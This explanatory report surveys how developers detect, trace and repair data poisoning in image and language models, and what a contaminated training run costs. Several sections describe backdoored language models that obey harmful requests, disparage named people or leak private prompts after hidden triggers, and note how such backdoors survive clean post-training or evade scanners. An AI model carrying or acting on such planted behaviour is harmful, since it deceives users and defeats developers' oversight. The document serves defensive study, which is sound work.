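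A developer could test each concept with 20 pictures instead of 1,000 and raise an alarm if at least ten are wrong. If a model gets 8% of pictures wrong for an unpoisoned concept, the test will raise a false alarm about once in a million tries. If it gets 75% wrong for a poisoned concept, the test will detect the problem 99.6% of the time. Covering all 22,833 English words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic would take about 457,000 pictures per checkpoint. Pictures for many of those words, such as "neon" or "palette", are harder to judge than pictures for "dog", so the developer should compare each word's score with its score at an earlier checkpoint.

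A smaller test is also useful, because poisoning one concept damages related ones. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in SDXL with 100 samples and measured the failure rate across 2,000 concepts.

| Closeness to the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% |
| Close | 13 | 69% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% |
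| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% |

A tester who checked 200 of the 2,000 concepts at random would have a 10% chance of including the poisoned one, but about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 19 badly damaged concepts. The tester would have to look at each concept's results separately, because the average failure rate over all 2,000 would rise by only about one percentage point.

An automatic classifier can also miss early signs of damage. Some of the pictures that it counted as correct were incoherent, including a dog with six legs. Volunteers rated only 40% of the pictures it counted as correct as usable after 25 poison samples, and 20% after 50. People looking at a few pictures of each concept might therefore notice the damage before the classifier's scores fell far.

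The test works best when a developer is updating an existing model, because the new model's score on each concept can be compared with the previous version's. In a run from scratch, early checkpoints draw most things badly, so a poisoned concept will stand out only after the model has learned to draw the others. The test also covers only the concepts on its list, and a list of dictionary words leaves out most artists' names and minor fictional characters, which are the easiest subjects to poison. A developer could add names taken from the captions, but the classifier would also have to recognize each artist's work.

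## Can tests of a finished model reveal poisoned data?

Tests of a finished model can quickly reveal that poison has corrupted a common concept. They usually miss hidden triggers, and they can't show whether a slight loss of quality came from poison or from ordinary bad data. After a test exposes a fault, the developer still has to establish that poison caused it and find the samples responsible, which can take far more work than the test.

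### Noticing a corrupted concept

Concept tests for checkpoints also work on the finished model, and after release users try far more prompts than any tester could. Shan and colleagues poisoned concepts in SDXL with 200 samples each, then tried more than 300 prompts per concept, such as requests for a blue dog or a dog in the Amazon rainforest. The model drew the wrong thing about 90% of the time for every type of prompt.

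With 100 poison samples, the concepts closest to the target failed nearly as often as the target itself, so a tester needs fairly few pictures to find the damage. A tester could pick 290 of the experiment's 2,000 concepts at random, generate five pictures of each, and investigate any concept with at least three wrong pictures. At the measured failure rates, these 1,450 pictures would give about a 92% chance of noticing the attack. If the damage had stayed within the target concept, the chance would be only about 14%.

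With 300 samples the attack would be easier still to notice, because even the 52 loosely related concepts failed 55% of the time.

### Why a hidden trigger passes the usual tests

Standard tests reveal little because a model with a backdoor answers normally unless its hidden trigger is present. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, and others made it criticise a particular person. On average, the models' scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models.

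Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, did shift by up to 10%. They fell in models that had learned to answer harmful requests and rose in models that had learned to be negative. But the researchers could see these shifts only because they had also trained an unpoisoned version of each model, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

If a backdoor's trigger has a meaning, related terms can also set it off, much as Nightshade's damage spreads to related concepts. Hughes and colleagues taught one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. It also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, although neither name was part of the attack. A tester therefore has more chances to come across this kind of backdoor than one triggered by a nonsense phrase, which has no related names to try.

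### Searching a language model for a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When the scanner feeds a model the formatting markers that normally begin a chat, the model may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious fragments for two signs. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word) away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes a fixed response much more predictable. The fragment doesn't have to contain the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

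Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search, which a tester could use if they knew which behaviour to look for but not its trigger. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into about 150 prompts, then ranked these insertions by how often the behaviour appeared. That takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The search is much harder when the trigger is a phrase, since 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token combinations.

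Another method compares the suspect model with a clean one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. They used roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts for this, so the clean model learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger. They then gave both models new prompts and calculated

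s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect model and the retrained clean model at layer l for prompt x. A high score suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger in the model's parameters without running the model. The table compares the four methods. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

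| Method | Parameters in the models tested | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: memorised text | 270 million to 14 billion | The model's parameters | Detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues: token search | 1 billion to 70 billion | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 |
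| Haselhorst and colleagues: comparison of activations | Mostly 7 billion | The model's parameters, a clean model and ordinary prompts | Top-ten ranking scores of 0.30 to 0.80 for eight backdoors, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.02 |
| Khilar: parameters alone | About 360 million | The model's parameters | Identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |

Microsoft's scanner was tested on only thirteen clean models, too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms. The true rate could be about 20%. The scanner also works less well when the backdoor's response varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise, that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples, on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence for it.

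The researchers' own method requires a clean model for comparison. If the developer's comparison model had been trained on the same poisoned web pages, both models might respond to the trigger in the same way, leaving no difference to detect. The method also requires test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts.

Creators' poison would probably leave fainter traces than the backdoors in these studies. Most of the ToxScreen models learned their backdoors through fine-tuning on data that was 10% poisoned, whereas a few hundred web pages would be a tiny share of pretraining data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether detectors that score well on standard benchmarks can find backdoors in practice.

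On the other hand, a website owner can't use some of the best ways to evade a scanner, because they control only the data. Khilar's method failed on all 16 backdoors from an attacker who had prepared for it, but that attacker controlled which parts of the model changed during training.

Other tools detect a trigger when somebody uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe ranked the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time, although its training examples had not included the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that triggered prompts could be separated from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the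 triggers. Such a tool could raise an alarm after release, but it can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

### Was it poison or ordinary data?

Models have accidental weaknesses, so a phrase that reliably sets off bad behaviour isn't proof of poisoning. Hughes and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, and found that 97% of random tokens made it call harmful requests safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but the ranking meant little because almost any token had the same effect.

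To separate planted triggers from accidental weaknesses, the researchers calculated

ρ(c) = σ(request with c) / σ(request alone)

Here c is a candidate trigger, and σ measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the way refusal depends on the model's parameters. A planted trigger bypasses the normal refusal mechanism, so σ falls. Most planted triggers had a ρ below 0.8, while most accidental weaknesses had a higher ρ.

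If an image model consistently draws one object when asked for another, that suggests its training data was poisoned. A model that has seen too few hats might draw bad hats, but one of Shan and colleagues' poisoned models drew bananas when asked for hats. Its attention maps for the word "hat" also highlighted the banana. But a large batch of accidentally mislabelled pictures could have a similar effect.

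A tester who sees only a model's output can't always tell whether somebody planted a preference in its data. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, checked 79,200 pictures from nine image generators by hand for brand logos. For nearly every object that appeared with branding, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded pictures. The researchers attributed this to imbalances in ordinary web data, but they also showed that poisoning could produce the same kind of preference, making a model draw Pepsi when asked for cola.

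The developer therefore has to examine the training data for the affected subject. ConceptLens, a tool by Chang and colleagues, does this with an existing model that processes both pictures and text. It measures how well a picture fits its caption, how confidently the model can predict a hidden caption word from the picture, and which part of the picture the model associates with each word. A detector learns the normal range of these measurements from clean pictures and flags anything outside it. In a test with 500 dog pictures, ConceptLens caught every Nightshade sample and wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean pictures. It could not detect the Pepsi poison, because a picture of Pepsi matches the word "cola".

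A complaint about one concept makes such a detector much more useful. Suppose a dataset of 600 million pictures contains 12,000 Nightshade pictures of dogs and 600,000 clean pictures with "dog" in their captions. If the error rates from the small test hold, checking only the dog pictures would flag all the poison and 2,400 clean pictures, for a precision of 83%. Checking the whole dataset would flag 2.4 million clean pictures, for a precision of 0.5%.

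### Tracing an output back to its samples

The search that confirms Nightshade as the cause of a fault also finds the poisoned samples. Similarly, once a developer has found a trigger, a plain text search will find every document that contains it. When a fault isn't tied to a particular phrase or subject, the developer needs a way to trace an output to the data that caused it.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) introduced the problem as "poison traceback" and proposed a solution. The method requires the model, all its training data, and the exact input and wrong output. It groups training samples by their effect on the model's parameters, makes the model approximately forget one group, and checks whether the wrong output becomes less likely. If the wrong output is no less likely, the method clears that group and continues with the rest.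 In one example, the loss for the wrong output (higher means less likely) was 0.09 initially, 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent group, and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method had precision of at least 98.4% and recall of at least 96.8%. But the models tested were classifiers, for which a wrong answer is easy to define, and the backdoor attacks on image classifiers poisoned 10% of the data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method works less well when the training data is unbalanced, as web data is.

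Data attribution instead estimates how much each training sample contributed to an output. A standard formula is

influence ≈ gₒᵀ H⁻¹ gₛ

Here gₛ is the sample's gradient, gₒ is the gradient for the output under investigation, and H is the curvature of the training error. The score is high if training on the sample would change the parameters in a way that makes the output more likely. The calculation is slow. In the *Poison Forensics* experiments with models trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million pictures, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

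Compression has since made attribution practical for much larger models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculated a 70-billion-parameter model's gradient for each of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, then stored the gradients in compressed form for repeated searches. The table scales their measurements up to 5 billion documents, assuming the same equipment and costs proportional to the number of documents.

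| | 3.8 million examples, measured | 5 billion documents, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for the smaller index | 358 GB | 470 TB |
| Time for 1,000 searches | 3.7 minutes | 3.4 days |
| Storage for a larger, more accurate index | 1.4 TB | 1,900 TB |
| Time for 1,000 searches | 14 minutes | 13 days |

Building the index costs far more than searching it, because the developer has to calculate a gradient for every document. If each document has 1,000 tokens and a gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 1.5 million hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. At $4 an hour, the rate implied by the Stable Diffusion figures, those hours would cost about $6 million. If the model saw each document only once during training, retraining it would cost roughly the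 same.

Developers can reduce the cost by shortening the documents or calculating the gradients with a smaller model. A model with 7 billion parameters would lower the estimate to about $600,000, though its gradients may not match those of the larger model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, also uses a separate reference model and compressed gradients. It calls full gradients for every document "infeasible at LLM scale". *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents an attribution library that is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest existing ones.

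Even a practical search would identify suspicious training examples without proving that they caused the effect. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues measured the real effects of individual examples by retraining a model with each one left out. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a language model rated the relevance of the top search result for each of 1,000 outputs, and the average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers have not tested the method on a full pretraining dataset. Poisoned samples are also hard to identify individually, because many samples produce the effect together and each contributes only a little.

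A company that builds on somebody else's model can scan it for triggers and test its outputs, but it usually can't trace a problem back to the poisoned samples, because it doesn't have the original training data. It has to ask the original developer to find them.

### Which poison may never come to light

A Nightshade attack on "dog" or "cubism" is easy to find after training, since users will report incorrect pictures and the developer will know which part of the dataset to search. Nightshade pictures that protect a little-known illustrator's style could go unnoticed for as long as the model exists. Few people will ask for that style, and the illustrator, who is most likely to check, has no reason to report a bad imitation.

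Trigger scanners don't help with Poison Fountain's code, which appears to contain no trigger and may only lower the model's programming score. A user might report a specific mistake, such as a wrong figure for the Earth's radius, but developers who searched the data for that figure would miss Poison Fountain's other errors. ShieldFont's swapped words are probably too diluted to cause a noticeable fault.

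A false or hostile claim about a person or company is also hard to recognise as poison, because the model's answer may look like an ordinary opinion. Hughes and colleagues considered this the stealthiest attack in their collection. They trained six models to speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up, and the strongest version for each model worked 55 to 100% of the time. No unusual word triggers the behaviour, so a token search won't find it, and testers have little reason to check that subject unless they already suspect it.

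## What has a developer spent by the time contamination is found?

By the end of the final training run, the developer of a leading language model has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer of a video generator may have spent tens of millions. If the model turns out to be too contaminated to use, the developer loses the computing time, the electricity and the months spent on training. It keeps the chips, the code, the clean data and most of what it learned from earlier experiments. For the largest companies, the delay can cost more than the lost computing time.

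### What a single run costs

Developers rarely disclose what a training run costs, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. The figures in the table come from Fortune (2024), *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. The Stable Diffusion figure is the one Shan and colleagues cited.

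| Model | Year | Cost of the final run | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text) | 2020 | Over $4.6 million | A cloud company's estimate |
| Stable Diffusion, first version (images) | 2022 | $600,000 | 150,000 processor-hours |
| GPT-4 (text) | 2023 | $40 million | Value lost by the chips, plus electricity |
| Hailuo 02 (video) | 2025 | $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million | Estimated computation at rental prices |
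| Grok 4 (text) | 2025 | $490 million | 246 million processor-hours at rental prices |

The figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million but didn't specify what that included. Cottier and colleagues got a lower number because they counted only the value OpenAI's chips lost during the training run and the electricity the chips used. When they priced models at cloud rental rates instead, the results were about twice as high on average. Epoch AI estimated $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 by both methods, but it had to infer the number of processor-hours from xAI's vague public statements.

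The $600,000 spent on Stable Diffusion is no longer a good guide to what developers spend. Grok 4 cost about 800 times as much, and even Hailuo 02, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, cost about 30 times as much by the middle estimate.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rate at 3.5 times a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, these rates would bring the cost to about $740 million and $2.6 billion, respectively, by July 2026. But according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run with a published estimate had cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 by then. The underlying database covers only some models, so the newest runs may well cost more than any figure in the table.

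Final runs are a fairly small part of developers' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. Among Chinese developers, the share was about 23% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. These shares cover all of a company's final runs in the period, so losing one run would cost less. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on Hailuo, the company's video model, and falls to about 12% without it.

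### Computing time

A discarded run uses up only a small part of the hardware's value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the equipment used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their figure for the run itself. They calculate the hardware cost of a run roughly as

cost ≈ V × (h ÷ 8,760) × d

Here V is the value of one chip at the start of training (including its share of the server and network), h is the total chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The rate at which chips lose value, d, is about 0.32 in their model, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after a year. Chips now become outdated somewhat faster. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which would leave a year-old chip with about 67% of its value. At either rate, a 100-day run uses up roughly a tenth of the chips' value, and the developer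 can use the chips again for the next run.

A developer that rents its chips loses the whole fee for the time spent on the run, but abandoning the run early may not reduce the bill. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, under contracts of up to 20 years. A company with contracts like these keeps paying after it stops a contaminated run, but it can use the chips for another model or for its customers.

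Nearly all the money the developer loses was spent training on clean data. If a $300 million run covers 10 trillion tokens, training on a million tokens costs $30. The 250 documents used to plant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, so training on them would cost about $13.

### Electricity

The largest training run now draws over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*. If a run draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, it uses

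100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 MWh, or 216 GWh

Epoch AI's model of a large US data centre uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices in the states where companies build data centres. At that price, 216 GWh costs about $18 million. In the same model, owning and running a data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Electricity makes up about 7% of that, based on the model's inputs, so a run with an $18 million power bill would cost about $260 million in total.

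The estimate for Grok 4 gives a similar picture. Epoch AI started from the maximum power of the H100, the Nvidia chip that xAI used, which is 0.7 kilowatts. It then multiplied by 2.03 for other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and losses, and by 0.75 because chips in training don't run at full power all the time:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $26 million, or 5% of the $490 million. Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up 2 to 6% of the total cost of developing four earlier models, including staff. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a run by only about 5 to 7%.

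A developer cannot recover the energy used in a contaminated training run. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Epoch AI estimates that the training also consumed about 750 million litres of water and caused emissions equivalent to 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Repeating a run of that size would use that much energy and water again and cause the same emissions.

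Getting enough electricity can be harder than paying for it. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and that companies have struggled to get enough grid connections. A developer that has to repeat a training run may therefore need to postpone another project to free up electricity, even if it can afford the bill.

### Data collection and labelling

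Most training text costs a developer very little. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) write in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers have historically collected it "for virtually no cost". Much of it comes from the free archive Common Crawl. Some publishers and social media platforms have negotiated paid licences, but most people who wrote the text receive nothing.

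Kandpal and Raffel calculated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without pausing to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per thousand words, or about $150 for a novel. Even at this deliberately low price, writing the data would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

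This measures the unpaid work behind a model rather than anything the developer spent or could lose, but it shows how far the Nightshade team is from its goal of making a licence the sensible choice. Developers pay almost nothing for most of their data. Kandpal and Raffel examined ten organisations, and paying even these low rates for all of their data would have cost eight of them more than 10% of their annual revenue, including three for which it would have cost more than their entire revenue. Licensing the work of one artist or one publisher would cost far less than replacing a whole dataset.

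Labelling costs more per sample. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for people who annotate training data. If a developer wants 100,000 example answers for post-training and each takes six minutes to write, the 10,000 hours of work would cost between $10,000 and $500,000. That is still small compared with the cost of a large final training run.

A failed training run doesn't damage the clean data, so once the developer knows which samples are poisoned, it can delete them and train on the rest. If it can trace the poison only to a source, such as a group of websites, it may have to discard good pages along with bad ones. Replacements could be hard to collect, because pages change or disappear and, as Kandpal and Raffel note, a growing number of site owners ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. A copy of the web made before a site began using a poisoning tool can therefore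 become more valuable than a new crawl.

Some website owners use decoy pages, such as Cloudflare's maze or the gibberish that Nepenthes generates, to make crawling more expensive. The crawler's operator pays to download, store and filter these pages, and the crawler loses time it could have used to collect real ones. The operator can't recover the money or time, but can limit the loss by capping the number of pages the crawler takes from each site.

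Decoy pages won't noticeably raise the cost of a large final training run. Nepenthes pages imitating web text passed FineWeb's filters at a rate of 6.7%, so 67,000 of every million would get through. Even if each contained 1,000 tokens, training on them would cost only about $2,000 at $30 per million tokens. The pages can still be a nuisance to whoever runs the crawler, particularly a small company.

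### Staff and earlier experiments

Staff are usually the largest expense after computing. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost, including their company shares. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of that year. Both staff figures include employees who had nothing to do with training.

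Before the final run, the developer has also paid for experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run alone. Denain and Wu's shares imply a higher ratio, about 4 to 10, but their totals include basic research and abandoned models that contribute little or nothing to any particular release. The lower range is therefore a better guide to what a developer has spent on one model.

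Most of this preparation remains useful after a failed run. Engineers can reuse the training software, the model's design, example answers written for post-training, and settings such as the size of each parameter update. Ratings of the contaminated model's answers are less useful, because its replacement will answer differently.

If trial runs used the same contaminated data, the developer needs to recheck their results. A small amount of poison is unlikely to have changed which software settings worked best, but it could have affected a comparison between two data sources, especially if one contained most of the poison. The developer may then have to repeat some trials before it can trust its choice of data.

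The developer has already spent staff time supervising the lost run and must spend more to find the cause. Engineers found the software bug in SmolLM3 within a day, but tracing a vague decline in quality through billions of documents could occupy a team for much longer and keep it from working on the next model.

### One $300 million run at five stages

Suppose a developer has spent $150 million on trial runs and other experiments and plans a final run that will cost $300 million. If electricity makes up 7% of the final run's cost, the run will use about 250 GWh, which takes 104 days at 100 megawatts. If staff account for a third of the total cost, they add $225 million. In the table, the developer pays two-thirds of this staff cost before the run starts, and spending during the run is spread evenly over the 104 days.

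These inputs are illustrative but fall within the ranges that Cottier and colleagues found. The table leaves out data, most of which costs little to collect and survives in any case. The losses column shows what the developer would lose by discarding the model and restarting the final run. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| When the developer finds the contamination | Spent on the final run | Spent on staff and experiments | Total spent | Lost with the model | Days of training lost |
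|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0, apart from any trials it has to repeat | 0 |
| 10% of the way through | 30 | 308 | 338 | 38 | 10 |
| 50% of the way through | 150 | 338 | 488 | 188 | 52 |
| At the end | 300 | 375 | 675 | 375 | 104 |
| After release | 300 | 375 | 675, plus launch and customer support | 375, plus the cost of withdrawing the model | 104, plus the time since training ended |

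A developer can reuse most of its preparation, so restarting wastes almost nothing at first and more with each day of training. Hugging Face lost only about 9% of the planned run when it restarted SmolLM3 because of a software bug. If it had noticed the fault at the end, it would have lost eleven times as much training.

Halfway through the run, the developer has spent $188 million it can't recover, and finishing would cost another $188 million. The developer should continue only if the finished model, faults included, would be worth more than the remaining cost and more than any other use of the chips. A model with one corrupted art style might easily be worth finishing, while one that writes noticeably worse code might not.

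The table assumes the worst case, in which the developer has to discard everything. If the poison entered with a new batch of data 80% of the way through, the developer could restart from a checkpoint saved just before that point and lose only the last fifth of the run, or about $75 million. If the poison is scattered through the data from the beginning, no late checkpoint is clean, and the loss depends on whether the model can be repaired.

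A developer that finds contamination after release may lose less overall than one that finds it earlier, because the model has been earning money in the meantime. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho report that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development. If Altman and Amodei are right, a model that sells well for long enough may have paid for itself before anyone finds the fault. But their companies spend that income on the next, more expensive model, so withdrawing a product early would leave them short of money for its successor.

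### When delay costs more than computing

A developer that discards a model at the end of a 104-day run needs about another 104 days to replace it, unless it can assign more chips to the second attempt. According to Epoch AI, training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, since a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. A fault discovered at the end of a nine-month run could delay a product by most of a year.

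The same progress makes the second attempt somewhat cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the original $300 million model would cost about $220 million after 104 days. But competitors benefit too, so a model that would have been among the best when the first run ended may be ordinary by the end of the second.

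For a company the size of Anthropic, a delay could easily cost more than the discarded run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. That comes to $19 billion over 104 days, so a delay that reduced revenue by 2% would cost about $380 million, slightly more than the $375 million lost with the model in the table. Serving fewer customers would also take less computing, which would offset part of the loss. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion, according to Forlini. If each lost dollar of revenue saved about 50 cents of computing, the delay would have to reduce revenue by about 4% to cost as much as the run.

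Anthropic's recent results suggest that losses of this size are plausible. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company and attributed partly to competitors having better models. Another five percentage points of growth would have brought in $580 million more. Mowshowitz also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the models. A company whose new model is late can also keep selling its old one, which limits the loss.

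The computing cost of a $300 million run looks modest compared with what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing overall. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $300 million would cover less than three days at that rate. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and $300 million is 0.6% of that.

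For smaller developers, losing a training run costs more than a delay. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Hailuo brought in about a third of its revenue that year. At that rate, three months without income from Hailuo would have cost the company about $6 million. Losing the final run of Hailuo 02 would have cost about $18 million by Denain and Wu's middle estimate, three times as much as the delay and about a third of the company's revenue for those nine months.

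## How much of a contaminated model can be saved?

If poison has made a model slightly worse at everything, a developer can probably recover most of the lost quality by training it further on clean data. A planted trigger or a corrupted concept is harder to remove, and repairs that take little compute often weaken it without erasing it. Retraining without the poison is the most dependable fix, but it works only if the developer has found nearly all of the poison. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, so a repair that worked in an experiment may fail at full scale.

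### Blocking the affected outputs

The cheapest option is to leave the model as it is and filter its prompts or answers, but the developer has to know what to block. Once a scan has found a trigger, a simple program can reject every prompt that contains it. The program should also look for fragments of the trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

Blocking a corrupted concept can do more harm than good. In the experiment that poisoned one concept in SDXL with 100 samples, the developer would have had to block 18 closely related concepts as well. Few customers would miss a little-known art style and similar styles, but many would object if an image generator couldn't draw dogs, puppies and huskies. If Poison Fountain's code has made a model slightly worse at programming, the developer has no specific concept to block.

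For language models, *UCD* (2025) describes a more flexible filter that works while the model answers. Two auxiliary models, one trained on the material to suppress and the other on material to keep, steer the main model's choice of words. The method is practical for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the developer needs examples of the bad data and has to run the extra models for every answer. Filters of this kind don't protect people who download a model's parameters and run it themselves.

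### Fine-tuning the model

A developer that knows the unwanted behaviour can train against it without knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues tried this on models that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers, which contradicted the behaviour but didn't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate below 30% but not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

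A developer that suspects nothing may still remove some poison by accident, because every commercial model goes through post-training. Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference for one company or product survived post-training. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that preference when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Effect after pretraining | Effect after clean post-training | Share remaining |
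|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

These results suggest that larger models lose a planted preference more easily. But with a hundredth as much poison, the initial effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model was smaller, and the model kept about a fifth of it. The experiment also covered only three pairs of companies.

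Other planted behaviours last longer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put the models through two stages of clean post-training, first on example answers and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

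- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger
- favouring a particular product or a false fact, with no trigger needed

The fourth behavior, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive, although the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The gibberish trigger survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

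A later experiment contradicts the idea that larger models recover more easily. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted triggers in the pretraining data of models that later became software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and used only clean data for post-training. With the most effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Post-training exposed the behaviour, which was rare after pretraining and emerged when the models had learned the format of a conversation.

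The content of the clean examples may explain part of this disagreement. Safety training directly contradicts a habit of obeying harmful requests, but clean examples don't show a model how to respond to a phrase that never appears in them. This doesn't explain why planted preferences faded faster in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

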